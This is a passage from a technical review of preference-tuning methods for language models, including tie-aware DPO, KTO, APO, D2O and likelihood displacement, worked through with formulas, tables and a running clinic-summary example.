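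In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements per pair, the results depended on which signal of preference strength was used. Agreement among annotators improved the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 3.0 points. Annotators' own ratings of strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response time did poorly, perhaps because the annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. Some of the improvement on MultiPref's own test set may come from the form of the loss, since even random strengths beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline there, though they did not help on RewardBench 2.

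The success of annotator agreement as a signal of preference strength is encouraging for genuine alternatives. If three annotators prefer A to D and one prefers D, while all four prefer A to B, ResponseRank learns a smaller gap between A and D than between A and B. But it does so by treating disagreement as a sign of weak preference. Even if all four annotators feel strongly about the order of the bullets, the method would still record a mild preference for A.

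### Letting judges declare a tie

Many developers discard close comparisons. The developers of Llama 3, for example, dropped pairs with similar responses from their DPO data, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* recounts. That paper keeps such pairs by replacing Bradley-Terry with either of two older models. The first, by Rao and Kupper, supposes that judges cannot perceive differences below some threshold:

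```
P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + ν * e^r(D))
P(D wins) = e^r(D) / (e^r(D) + ν * e^r(A))
P(tie)    = 1 - P(A wins) - P(D wins)
```

The researchers set ν to 3, so equally good responses tie half the time. If A's reward is 1 higher than D's, A wins 48 per cent of comparisons, D wins 11 per cent and the rest are ties. The second model, by Davidson, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley-Terry.

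When either model replaces Bradley-Terry in DPO, a tied pair pulls the gap between the implied rewards towards zero. The policy then keeps the reference model's probability ratio between the two responses, which may not be even. If the reference model makes A 50 times as likely as D, the loss on a tie is lowest when the policy does too.

For translation, the researchers sampled 32 versions of each sentence. The versions with the highest and lowest automatic quality scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. A model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone developed strong preferences between tied translations it had not seen. At a beta of 0.1, its reward gaps on those ties averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. Adding ties to the training data and using the Rao-Kupper loss reduced these to 0.0 and 1.3. This also raised accuracy at recognising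 ties from 33.1 to 71.7 per cent, but lowered accuracy on clear pairs from 87.1 to 74.5 per cent. Translation quality did not drop, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with ordinary DPO on clear pairs.

That first result suggests that discarding ties does not make a model neutral between the tied responses. A model trained only on pairs with clear winners may learn to favour A heavily over D, even if no pair in its data compared them.

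Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study what happens when judges must choose a winner between responses they consider tied. If judges break ties at random, Bradley-Terry underestimates the true gaps. With a tie parameter of 5, a gap of 1 is estimated as 0.58. An offset meant to correct this raised a very small model's accuracy on test pairs from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. With a larger model, the corrected version won 55.8 per cent of decided comparisons against DPO according to one judging model and 53.7 per cent according to another. The theory depends on ties being broken at random. If 40 per cent of judges choose D because they want costs first, their votes reflect a real preference and the smaller gap is correct.

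Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that a video reward model gave tied pairs sizeable score gaps under Bradley-Terry but near-zero gaps under a tie model. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in simple puzzles, found only small and inconsistent differences between including ties and leaving them out.

A tie label does not distinguish "equally good" from "good in different ways". Liu and colleagues labeled ties by asking language models whether two responses were equally good, yes or no. Their examples of pairs with almost no reward gap include both kinds. In one, two replies to someone who wants to take up running ask nearly the same question. In another, a user wants help buying a suit, and one reply asks about the budget while the other starts with measurements. Almost nothing would be lost by dropping one of the running replies,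 but dropping one of the suit replies would remove an approach that some shoppers prefer. The label also cannot show whether an individual finds two responses incomparable.

A tie also doesn't show whether both responses are acceptable. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) add that information in *DPL*, using GPT-4's scores out of 10. They note that about 17 per cent of pairs in UltraFeedback have roughly equal scores. If both responses score at least 7, their method fine-tunes on one and does not lower the probability of the other. If both score below 4, it lowers the probability of one without training the model to imitate either. Under this rule, D would avoid the penalty it receives from DPO, but the model would still not learn which readers want it.

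## KTO and labels of good and bad

In DPL, GPT-4 scores each response separately, so the scores can show that two responses are both good. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses separate judgements, but replaces the preference pair with a single response to a prompt, labelled only as desirable or undesirable. Such labels are cheaper and quicker to collect than comparisons, since a user can supply one by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

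Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. KTO builds the reference point and diminishing sensitivity into its loss function, and lets trainers weight gains and losses differently.

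### The loss and its reference point

In the formulas below, r is the log-ratio of policy to reference model, z0 is the reference point, and σ(t) is 1 / (1 + e^-t), which rises from 0 to 1 as t increases.

```
r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

loss if desirable    =  λ_D * ( 1 - σ( beta * (r - z0) ) )
loss if undesirable  =  λ_U * ( 1 - σ( beta * (z0 - r) ) )
```

A desirable response has a low loss if its log-ratio is well above z0, and an undesirable one if its log-ratio is well below.

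In theory, z0 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the policy. Sampling those responses would be slow, so KTO uses a rough estimate. It matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

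The reference point, z0, limits how much the policy gains by favoring a general style. Suppose the policy makes summary A of the clinic report more likely by making all bulleted text more likely. The mismatched responses that contain bullets also become more likely, so z0 rises and A's margin over it grows little. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what makes A a good response to its own prompt.

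The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. If one label is much more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting them so that the desirable examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight.

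### One update in each direction

The gradient of the loss moves the policy's parameters in the direction

```
± λ * beta * s * (1 - s) * gradient of log π(y|x)

s = σ( beta * (r - z0) )
```

The sign is positive for a desirable response and negative for an undesirable one. At the start of training, r and z0 are zero and s is 0.5, so with a beta of 0.1 and weights of 1, every example has a push of 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025.

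Suppose z0 has reached 4 later in training. Summary A is labeled desirable and has a log-ratio of 10, 6 above the reference point, so s is σ(0.6), or 0.65, and A's loss is 0.35. The update raises A's probability with a push of 0.023, nearly as strong as at the start.

Summary B, with the wrong waiting time, has an undesirable label and a log-ratio of −20, which is 24 below the reference point. Both s, which is σ(−2.4), and the loss are therefore 0.08. The update lowers B's probability further, but with a push of only 0.008, because training has already made B much less likely. In KTO, the push on each summary depends on its own distance from z0, whereas DPO would give A and B a shared weight that depended on the gap between their log-ratios.

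### Turning pairs into labels

Most public feedback datasets contain preference pairs. To use them for KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues label every chosen response desirable and every rejected response undesirable. They call this "a naive assumption, made for the sake of simplicity" and expect that a more careful conversion would give better results.

The label "bad" is correct for B and defensible for C, the paragraph, if the user really needs bullets. It is wrong for D, which gives the same facts as A but puts costs first. The original pair recorded only that A beat D, and the conversion adds that D is bad. DPO's loss can fall while D's log-probability rises, if A's rises more. KTO's loss on D falls only if D's implicit reward falls relative to the reference point.

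Converting preference pairs into KTO labels can also mark a bad response as desirable. If both summaries in a pair falsely report a wait of 21 days, the preferred one is still labeled desirable, and the model is trained to imitate it, including the error.

As with the Plackett-Luce loss, a ranking gives D more credit than a single pair does. If a judge ranks the summaries A, D, C, B and the trainers split this ranking into pairs, D wins two comparisons and loses one. If the pairs are weighted equally, training initially pushes A, D, C and B in the proportions +3, +1, −1 and −3, so D becomes more likely.

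Some developers convert preference pairs into KTO's good and bad labels even when the rejected responses are probably acceptable. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes a dataset of doctors' replies and versions rewritten to be more soothing. For KTO, the soothing versions were labeled as preferred and the doctors' own replies as rejected, though a patient who wants a direct answer might well prefer the doctor's reply. In one training setup in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) treated a larger model's answers as chosen and the dataset's original reference responses as rejected, without judging individual pairs. They then split the pairs into labels for KTO.

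If the responses have scores, trainers can avoid some of these errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling responses that score above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and giving more weight to extreme scores. If A and D each scored 9 out of 10, a threshold of 7 would make both desirable.

Nath and colleagues object that two labels still discard too much information, and DPL adds a middle grade, "partially accepted", for scores from 4 up to 7. Its loss has a fine-tuning term for the better response, a contrast term between the two responses, and a direct penalty on the worse one. All three apply in full when an accepted response is preferred to a rejected one. When it is preferred to a partially accepted one, the contrast term has a weight of 0.75 and the direct penalty is dropped. Assuming the scores reflected the faults, B would receive the full penalty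 and C would be penalized only through the contrast term. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes another method, MAPPO, which multiplies beta for the rejected response by the gap in ratings, so D's term vanishes if the ratings are equal.

### Data that was binary from the start

The label is much safer when it records a separate judgement. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), a program is a positive example if it passes its tests and a negative one if it fails. Two correct programs that solve a problem in different ways can therefore both be positive. KTO can also use a problem for which every attempt failed, whereas DPO needs a passing program to make a pair. When the researchers drew both methods' training data from the same pool of programs, KTO scored higher than DPO on five of seven measures, but the largest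 difference was only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Thumbs-down clicks are less reliable. A click shows that one user did not want the response, which a lost comparison does not show. But the funder who wants costs first might click thumbs-down on A, so even an honest label does not distinguish a defect from a difference in taste.

### KTO's results in 2024 and since

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for one pass through UltraFeedback, once with KTO and once with DPO. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5 per cent and DPO 40.0, while the starting model had scored 39.0. KTO scored lower than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test, 31.2 to 36.5. Fixing KTO's reference point at zero lowered its GSM8K score to 49.5.

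KTO does not need a matching chosen response for each rejected one. When trained on only one response from each pair, it still scored 50.0 on GSM8K. In another test, training Llama-7B with KTO gave better results than DPO with all the pairs, even after up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples were removed and λ_D was raised to 13.33 to compensate.

A controlled comparison did not reproduce the large lead on GSM8K. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same code and data, changing only the method.

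| Model size (parameters) | DPO on GSM8K (%) | KTO on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 80.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored poorly because they often gave answers in the wrong format. In another 100 training runs at 1.5 billion parameters, none of the alternatives tested, which included KTO and APO, was significantly better than plain DPO. Li's pairs came from models' attempts at GSM8K problems, not from general chat data, so this does not directly refute the 2024 result, but it does suggest that the result depended on the setup.

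Other recent comparisons also show no consistent winner. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO had the higher win rate on news in three of five training setups and KTO in the other two. Changing the training data moved KTO's win rate from 41 to 83 per cent, far more than changing the method did in any setup.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that the KTO, DPO and starting versions of each of three small models scored within 0.15 points of one another on MT-Bench. Inside the models, KTO made chosen and rejected responses easier for a simple classifier to separate, while DPO made this harder in two of the three. The KTO result fits its loss, which sorts responses into two classes, but the better separation did not lead to better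 answers.

KTO is now one of several established options, and the main reason to choose it is the format of the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend it for binary or unbalanced feedback, and expect DPO to work better on pairs with few errors and contradictions. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to a model that refines a whole response in parallel instead of writing from left to right. A judging model preferred the tuned model's responses to the original's in 65.9 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3 per cent on another.

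### Examples that stop counting

KTO and DPO differ greatly in how they treat an example whose label contradicts the model. In the table, the margin is beta × (r − z0) for a desirable response in KTO and beta × g for a pair in DPO. A negative margin means the label contradicts the current model.

| Margin | KTO's weight, s(1 − s) | DPO's weight, w |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
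| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to examples that the model has already learned. They differ on the examples that contradict the model most, which get the most weight in DPO and almost none in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient tends to zero as its margin grows very large in either direction. They see this as a partial defence against label noise, since a desirable label on a response that the model has learned to avoid may well be a mistake.

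The margin measures how far training has moved a response, not how likely the response was to begin with. Every response starts with a margin of zero, so KTO begins to give an example less weight only after other examples have moved the model against its label. This would happen to the labels of the one reader in ten who wants costs first, after the other readers' labels had trained the model to avoid such summaries. Suppose this reader then sincerely labels a new 60-token costs-first summary "desirable". If z0 is zero and the model has made each token about half as likely as under the reference model, the margin is −4 and the label has 7 per cent of its original weight. If the summary were B with a mistaken label, that label would lose the same share of its weight.

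This is milder than PLC-DPO, which may train on a sincere minority label with the preference reversed. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can ignore necessary but hard-to-learn examples, and suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data. With a beta of 0.01, the margin in this example would be −0.4 and the label would keep 96 per cent of its weight, whether or not it was mistaken.

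### When the majority wins

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compare what the two methods do with contradictory preferences. Their Theorem 4.3 concerns a prompt with only two possible responses, where a share p of the preferences, more than half, favours y_a and the rest favour y_b. The best policy under DPO makes the minority's response more likely if

```
p^(1/beta) * π_ref(y_a|x)  <  (1 - p)^(1/beta) * π_ref(y_b|x)
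```

A KTO update, by contrast, always raises the probability of the majority's response relative to the other, provided that λ_D and λ_U are equal.

Suppose that 60 per cent prefer A, 40 per cent prefer D, and beta is 0.1. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against D by about 58, as calculated earlier. D remains more likely than A only if it was more than about 58 times as likely under the reference model. If it was 100 times as likely, it would still be 1.7 times as likely under DPO's best policy. If it was only 30 times as likely, A would become 1.9 times as likely as D.

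Gaps of that size are common between two specific long texts, but less likely between two broad kinds of summary. Even in the theorem's worst case, DPO moves the odds towards the majority, though not far enough to reverse them.

KTO's guarantee disadvantages the minority. DPO stops adjusting the model once its implied preference matches the 60 to 40 split. In KTO, A receives more desirable than undesirable labels and D the reverse, so the net push on each is proportional to 0.6 − 0.4. This push fades but never changes direction. With enough training, even a 51 to 49 split would drive D's probability towards zero, though more slowly than a unanimous verdict would.

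The weights can change this result. The net push on a response is upward if its share of desirable labels exceeds λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). This threshold is 50 per cent with equal weights, but 40 per cent with λ_D at 1.5 and λ_U at 1. The labels for and against D then cancel out, although A still gains on D. The threshold is the same whether labellers disagree because of taste or carelessness.

Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that favouring the majority "does not comport with many theories of fairness", such as Rawlsianism, which judges an arrangement largely by how it treats the worst-off. They add that models trained this way could make users' preferences more alike. But cheap labels could make it easier to collect feedback from under-represented groups and to serve different models to different people.

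### Choosing a direction for each response

Whether a response is "desirable" also depends on the model being trained. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the same response can improve a weak model and worsen a strong one. About 80 per cent of the chosen responses in their UltraFeedback data came from models weaker than the one they were training.

Their APO losses let trainers specify what should happen to each response. With R standing for beta times the log-ratio, the two main versions are

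```
APO-zero:  loss = -σ( R(chosen) ) + σ( R(rejected) )
APO-down:  loss =  σ( R(chosen) ) - σ( R(chosen) - R(rejected) )
```

Apart from a constant, APO-zero is the same as KTO on a converted pair with equal weights and z0 fixed at zero, so it pushes D down in the same way. APO-down lowers only the rejected response at first, then also lowers the chosen response as the gap between them widens.

APO-zero is appropriate when the chosen response is better than the model's usual output and the rejected one is worse. APO-down is appropriate when even the chosen response is worse than the model's usual output. The experiments broadly support this. On pairs mostly from weaker models, APO-down improved the MixEval-Hard score by 2.70 points and APO-zero by 0.80, though their gains on a second set of questions were almost equal (4.80 and 4.65). On CLAIR's revised responses, where APO-zero did best,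 APO-down lowered the score by 1.05 points.

Neither version suits a pair such as A and D, where both responses may be worth keeping. Such a pair would need a loss that raises the probability of both responses, or at least leaves D's unchanged. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose using a reward model's scores to choose a version for each pair, and that scheme could include such a loss.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports using APO on pairs generated by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same model sizes as in Olmo 3. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses a variant, APO-up, which adds a term to DPO that rewards raising the chosen response above its initial probability, and reports much more stable training.

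### Learning from rejected responses alone

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue that the chosen responses in safety training data are less trustworthy than the rejected ones. They found that some chosen responses were toxic, and they think people can identify harmful responses more easily than good ones. Their method, D2O, therefore uses human labels only to mark what to avoid.

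Simply pushing rejected responses down can ruin a model, because the loss says nothing about what should replace them. D2O adds responses that the model has written itself:

```
loss = -log σ(  beta  * average of log( π(own|x) / π_ref(own|x) )
              - alpha * log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) )  )
```

This method is DPO with the chosen response replaced by an average over several of the model's own responses (11 in the main experiments), so that the others dilute the effect of a harmful one. Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts with human-labelled responses. In the table, separate reward models score harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the trained model's response better than the starting model's.

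| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Rejected responses pushed down directly | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1 |
| D2O without the model's own responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4 |
| DPO with own responses as chosen | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |
| D2O, own responses written without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8 |

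D2O reduced harmfulness the most but also made the model somewhat less helpful. As the last row shows, harmfulness hardly fell without the instructions, including moral ones, that the researchers gave the model when sampling its own responses. D2O doesn't need human-approved examples, but it still needs reasonably good behaviour to move towards.

The method is appropriate when practically nobody would want the rejected responses, as with abusive language or instructions for theft. It would handle D badly because the model's own summaries would probably include some that lead with costs. The loss would then raise the probability of that kind of summary through the average, while lowering the probability of D itself. Duan and colleagues warn more generally that overly strict training may suppress valid content.

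## Where the probability goes when a response is pushed down

D2O adds the model's own responses to its loss because lowering the probability of a bad response does not determine what the model will write instead. Every DPO pair includes a chosen response, but the probability taken from the rejected response does not necessarily go to the chosen one.

Suppose a model gives summary A of the clinic report a probability of 30 per cent, summary D 20 per cent, and all other texts together 50 per cent. (Real summaries have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) Training then lowers A to 24 per cent and D to 2 per cent. A was 1.5 times as likely as D and is now 12 times as likely, so with a beta of 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the other texts rise to 74 per cent, and 6 of the 24 points they gain come from A, the response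 the judge preferred.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the loss improves but the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. They call the displacement benign if the texts that gain probability are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Other researchers had already noticed the fall and attributed it to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO.

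### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues showed that none of those conditions is necessary. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to respond with a single token indicating whether it agreed. After briefly fine-tuning the model on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table shows the chosen token's probability before and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

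| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
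| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the right answer, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

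### How the push reaches the chosen response

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and stores a vector W for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training on a pair of one-token responses moves the hidden vector in the direction W(chosen) − W(rejected). This also changes the score of every other token, depending on how closely its vector aligns with that direction.

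This illustration uses invented vectors with two entries. The first entry runs from disagreement to agreement, and "Never" is further towards disagreement than "No".

```
W(No) = (-2, 1)     W(Never) = (-3, 0)     W(Yes) = (2, 1)

direction of the update:  W(No) - W(Never) = (1, 1)

change in score:   No     -2 + 1 = -1
                   Never  -3 + 0 = -3
                   Yes     2 + 1 = +3
```

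The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, as the loss requires. But moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes". If "No" starts at 85 per cent, "Never" at 10 and "Yes" at 5, they end at 24, 0.4 and 76 per cent respectively. In real training the token vectors also change, which gives the chosen token some extra support.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The chosen token's probability falls faster when the dot product of the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors is larger, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align more closely with the difference between those two vectors.

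Longer responses have a hidden vector for each token. If the model represents the two responses similarly, an update that makes the rejected response's tokens less likely also affects the chosen response's tokens. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, estimates how strong this effect will be:

```
H(y) = sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts
       each token of response y to prompt x

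CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected)  -  H(chosen) · H(chosen)
```

The first term measures how much the rejected response overlaps with the chosen one, and the second measures how much the chosen response's tokens support one another. If H(chosen) is (3, 1), a rejected response with H = (4, 1) gives a score of 13 − 10 = 3, and one with H = (1, 3) gives 6 − 10 = −4. The first pair has the greater risk of displacement.

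The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector separately, so the score had to be tested on real models. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained three models on each group separately. Without exception, the higher a group's scores, the more probability the chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring group, they gained probability. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

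### Pairs of refusals

Displacement did serious harm when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained, and a judging model labeled each as a refusal or not. They treated a refusal as preferred over a harmful answer. If the responses were both refusals or both harmful answers, a reward model chose the preferred one.

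Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. A harmful answer was never preferred to a refusal in the data. DPO then lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

When both responses in a pair are refusals, the rejected one is usually a genuine alternative and acceptable. DPO lowered its probability, and because the model represented the two refusals similarly, the chosen refusal became less likely too. Much of the lost probability went to responses that complied with the request. Choosing the preferred refusals at random gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings did not cause the problem.

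Training only on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the data. Training only on pairs of harmful answers had a similar effect, which is less surprising because the chosen response in those pairs was harmful.

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies for displacement. When they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen response kept refusal rates from falling but raised them less than filtering did. Replacing the pairs with human-labelled responses from a varied set of models also avoided displacement.

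Filtering works largely by discarding pairs whose two responses are of the same kind. This protects acceptable refusals, but it also discards any evidence about which refusal is kinder or more informative. A loss that models ties explicitly, such as the Rao-Kupper version of DPO, might allow training on some of these pairs without changing either response's probability much.

Displacement is probably less harmful in general chat training. DPO often improves instruction-following, and Razin and colleagues infer that the probability there tends to go to responses that are just as good. Tasks with few right answers are more at risk. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to the drops in mathematics and reasoning performance that several groups have seen after DPO.

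### Small edits and similar representations

Razin and colleagues therefore recommend using pairs with "sufficiently distinct preferences". CLAIR's designers argued for the opposite, pairs that differ as little as possible. Much of the conflict arises because "similar" can mean two things.

An earlier paper by Pal and colleagues proposed a small edit distance as a warning sign for displacement. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiment with pairs ranked by edit distance and found that it did not predict which groups would show displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, even when the wording of the pairs was very close. Similarity in the model's hidden vectors did predict displacement, but not when they compared only the final hidden vector of each response.

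Two refusals can share few words and still have similar representations in the model, while a small edit can change how the model represents everything that follows. Minimal-contrast pairs therefore do not necessarily cause displacement, but they can, as A and B show. The two summaries are identical up to the waiting time, so the upward and downward pushes on those first words cancel exactly. At the number, training makes "12" more likely and "21" less likely. The words after the number are the same in both summaries, and training makes them more likely after "12" and less likely after "21". If the model's hidden vectors hardly depend on the number, the downward push also acts on the rest of A.

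Few pairs in ordinary datasets can be as close as A and B, so the result on edit distance does not show what happens with one-word edits. CLAIR's best results came with APO-zero, which counters displacement by raising the probability of the chosen response.

CHES does not distinguish degraded copies from genuine alternatives. D contains the same two sentences as A in a different order, and the model may well represent A and D as similarly as it does A and B. A filter based on the score could therefore discard both pairs or keep both. The score also depends on length. Nearly all the hidden vectors in Llama-3-8B have positive dot products with one another, so a longer rejected response tends to score higher, whatever it contains.

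*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs in a training curriculum and reports better results on UltraFeedback than those from two losses designed to prevent displacement.

### The squeezing effect

CHES predicts how far the chosen response's probability will fall, but for long responses it does not show which texts become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that much of the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

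Because of the way models turn scores into probabilities, an update that pushes down one option lowers its score and raises the score of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability. The most likely of the other options therefore gets the largest boost. In the table, a model chooses among four options, and a single large update (with a step size of 1) pushes one of them down.

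| Option | Before (%) | After pushing down S (%) | After pushing down P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 89.0 | 74.3 |
| Q | 15 | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| R | 4 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| S | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Pushing down S lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but lowers Q's by more than six. Q loses almost half of its probability because of a rejected response that the model hardly ever wrote, and this would happen even if Q were the kind of answer a judge preferred. Pushing down P, which the model writes often, raises the probability of all the others. This difference may be one reason rejected responses sampled from the model itself tend to work better than those from elsewhere.

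DPO also pushes the chosen response up. The side effects of the two pushes cancel where the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, but they need not cancel once the responses have diverged, because the pushes then act in different contexts.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models by training small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracking the probability each model assigned to the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, and the rejected ones fell fastest. The exception was a sequence made up of the model's most probable next token at each point in the chosen response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The most probable tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration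 of probability could explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses in each pair, then run DPO as usual. They argue that both are often reasonable answers, and that pushing down a rejected response causes less squeezing when that response is no longer unlikely. The table shows how often two judging models preferred the result to that of the normal procedure.

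| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge (%) | Win rate, Claude as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at first and better after DPO. This step suits a rejected response like D, but with one like B, the model would first learn to report the wrong waiting time and then have to unlearn it.

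In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues accept that squeezing describes a single downward update, but doubt that it describes a whole run of DPO. They collected the final model's answers to new prompts, then measured at saved checkpoints whether the upward and downward parts of each update moved the model towards those answers. On prompts like those in training, the upward part accounted for most of the movement, and the downward part had no clear influence on where the model ended up. On related prompts from another dataset, the downward part first moved the model away from the final answers and later towards them. Wang and colleagues think this late influence may help DPO to generalise. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that also take images, attributes squeezing to easy rejected responses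 whose downward push remains too strong after the model has learned to avoid them.

### Losses that limit the push

DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model does not prevent displacement, and Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The penalty is meant to cover every possible response, but they prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Under this narrower penalty, each response contributes t × log t, weighted by its reference probability, where t is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. That expression is lowest when t is 1/e, so lowering the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response below their reference values reduces the penalty. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a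 reward, which is very likely, the best policies for the narrower penalty leave both responses at no more than 37 per cent of their reference probability.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses an expression that is lowest at t = 1. In effect, it divides beta by t, so a chosen response that has fallen to half its original probability gets twice the beta. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and report competitive quality and less displacement than with DPO.

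The simplest remedy is still to add a fine-tuning term on the chosen response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that this term is hard to balance. With a beta of 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the extra term, fine-tuning contributes at least ten times as much to the push on the chosen response as DPO does, and its share grows as DPO's own weight shrinks. Their method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the policy can gain by pushing the rejected response down. In the DPO loss it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

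```
π_mix(rejected) = λ * π(rejected) + (1 - λ) * π_ref(rejected)
```

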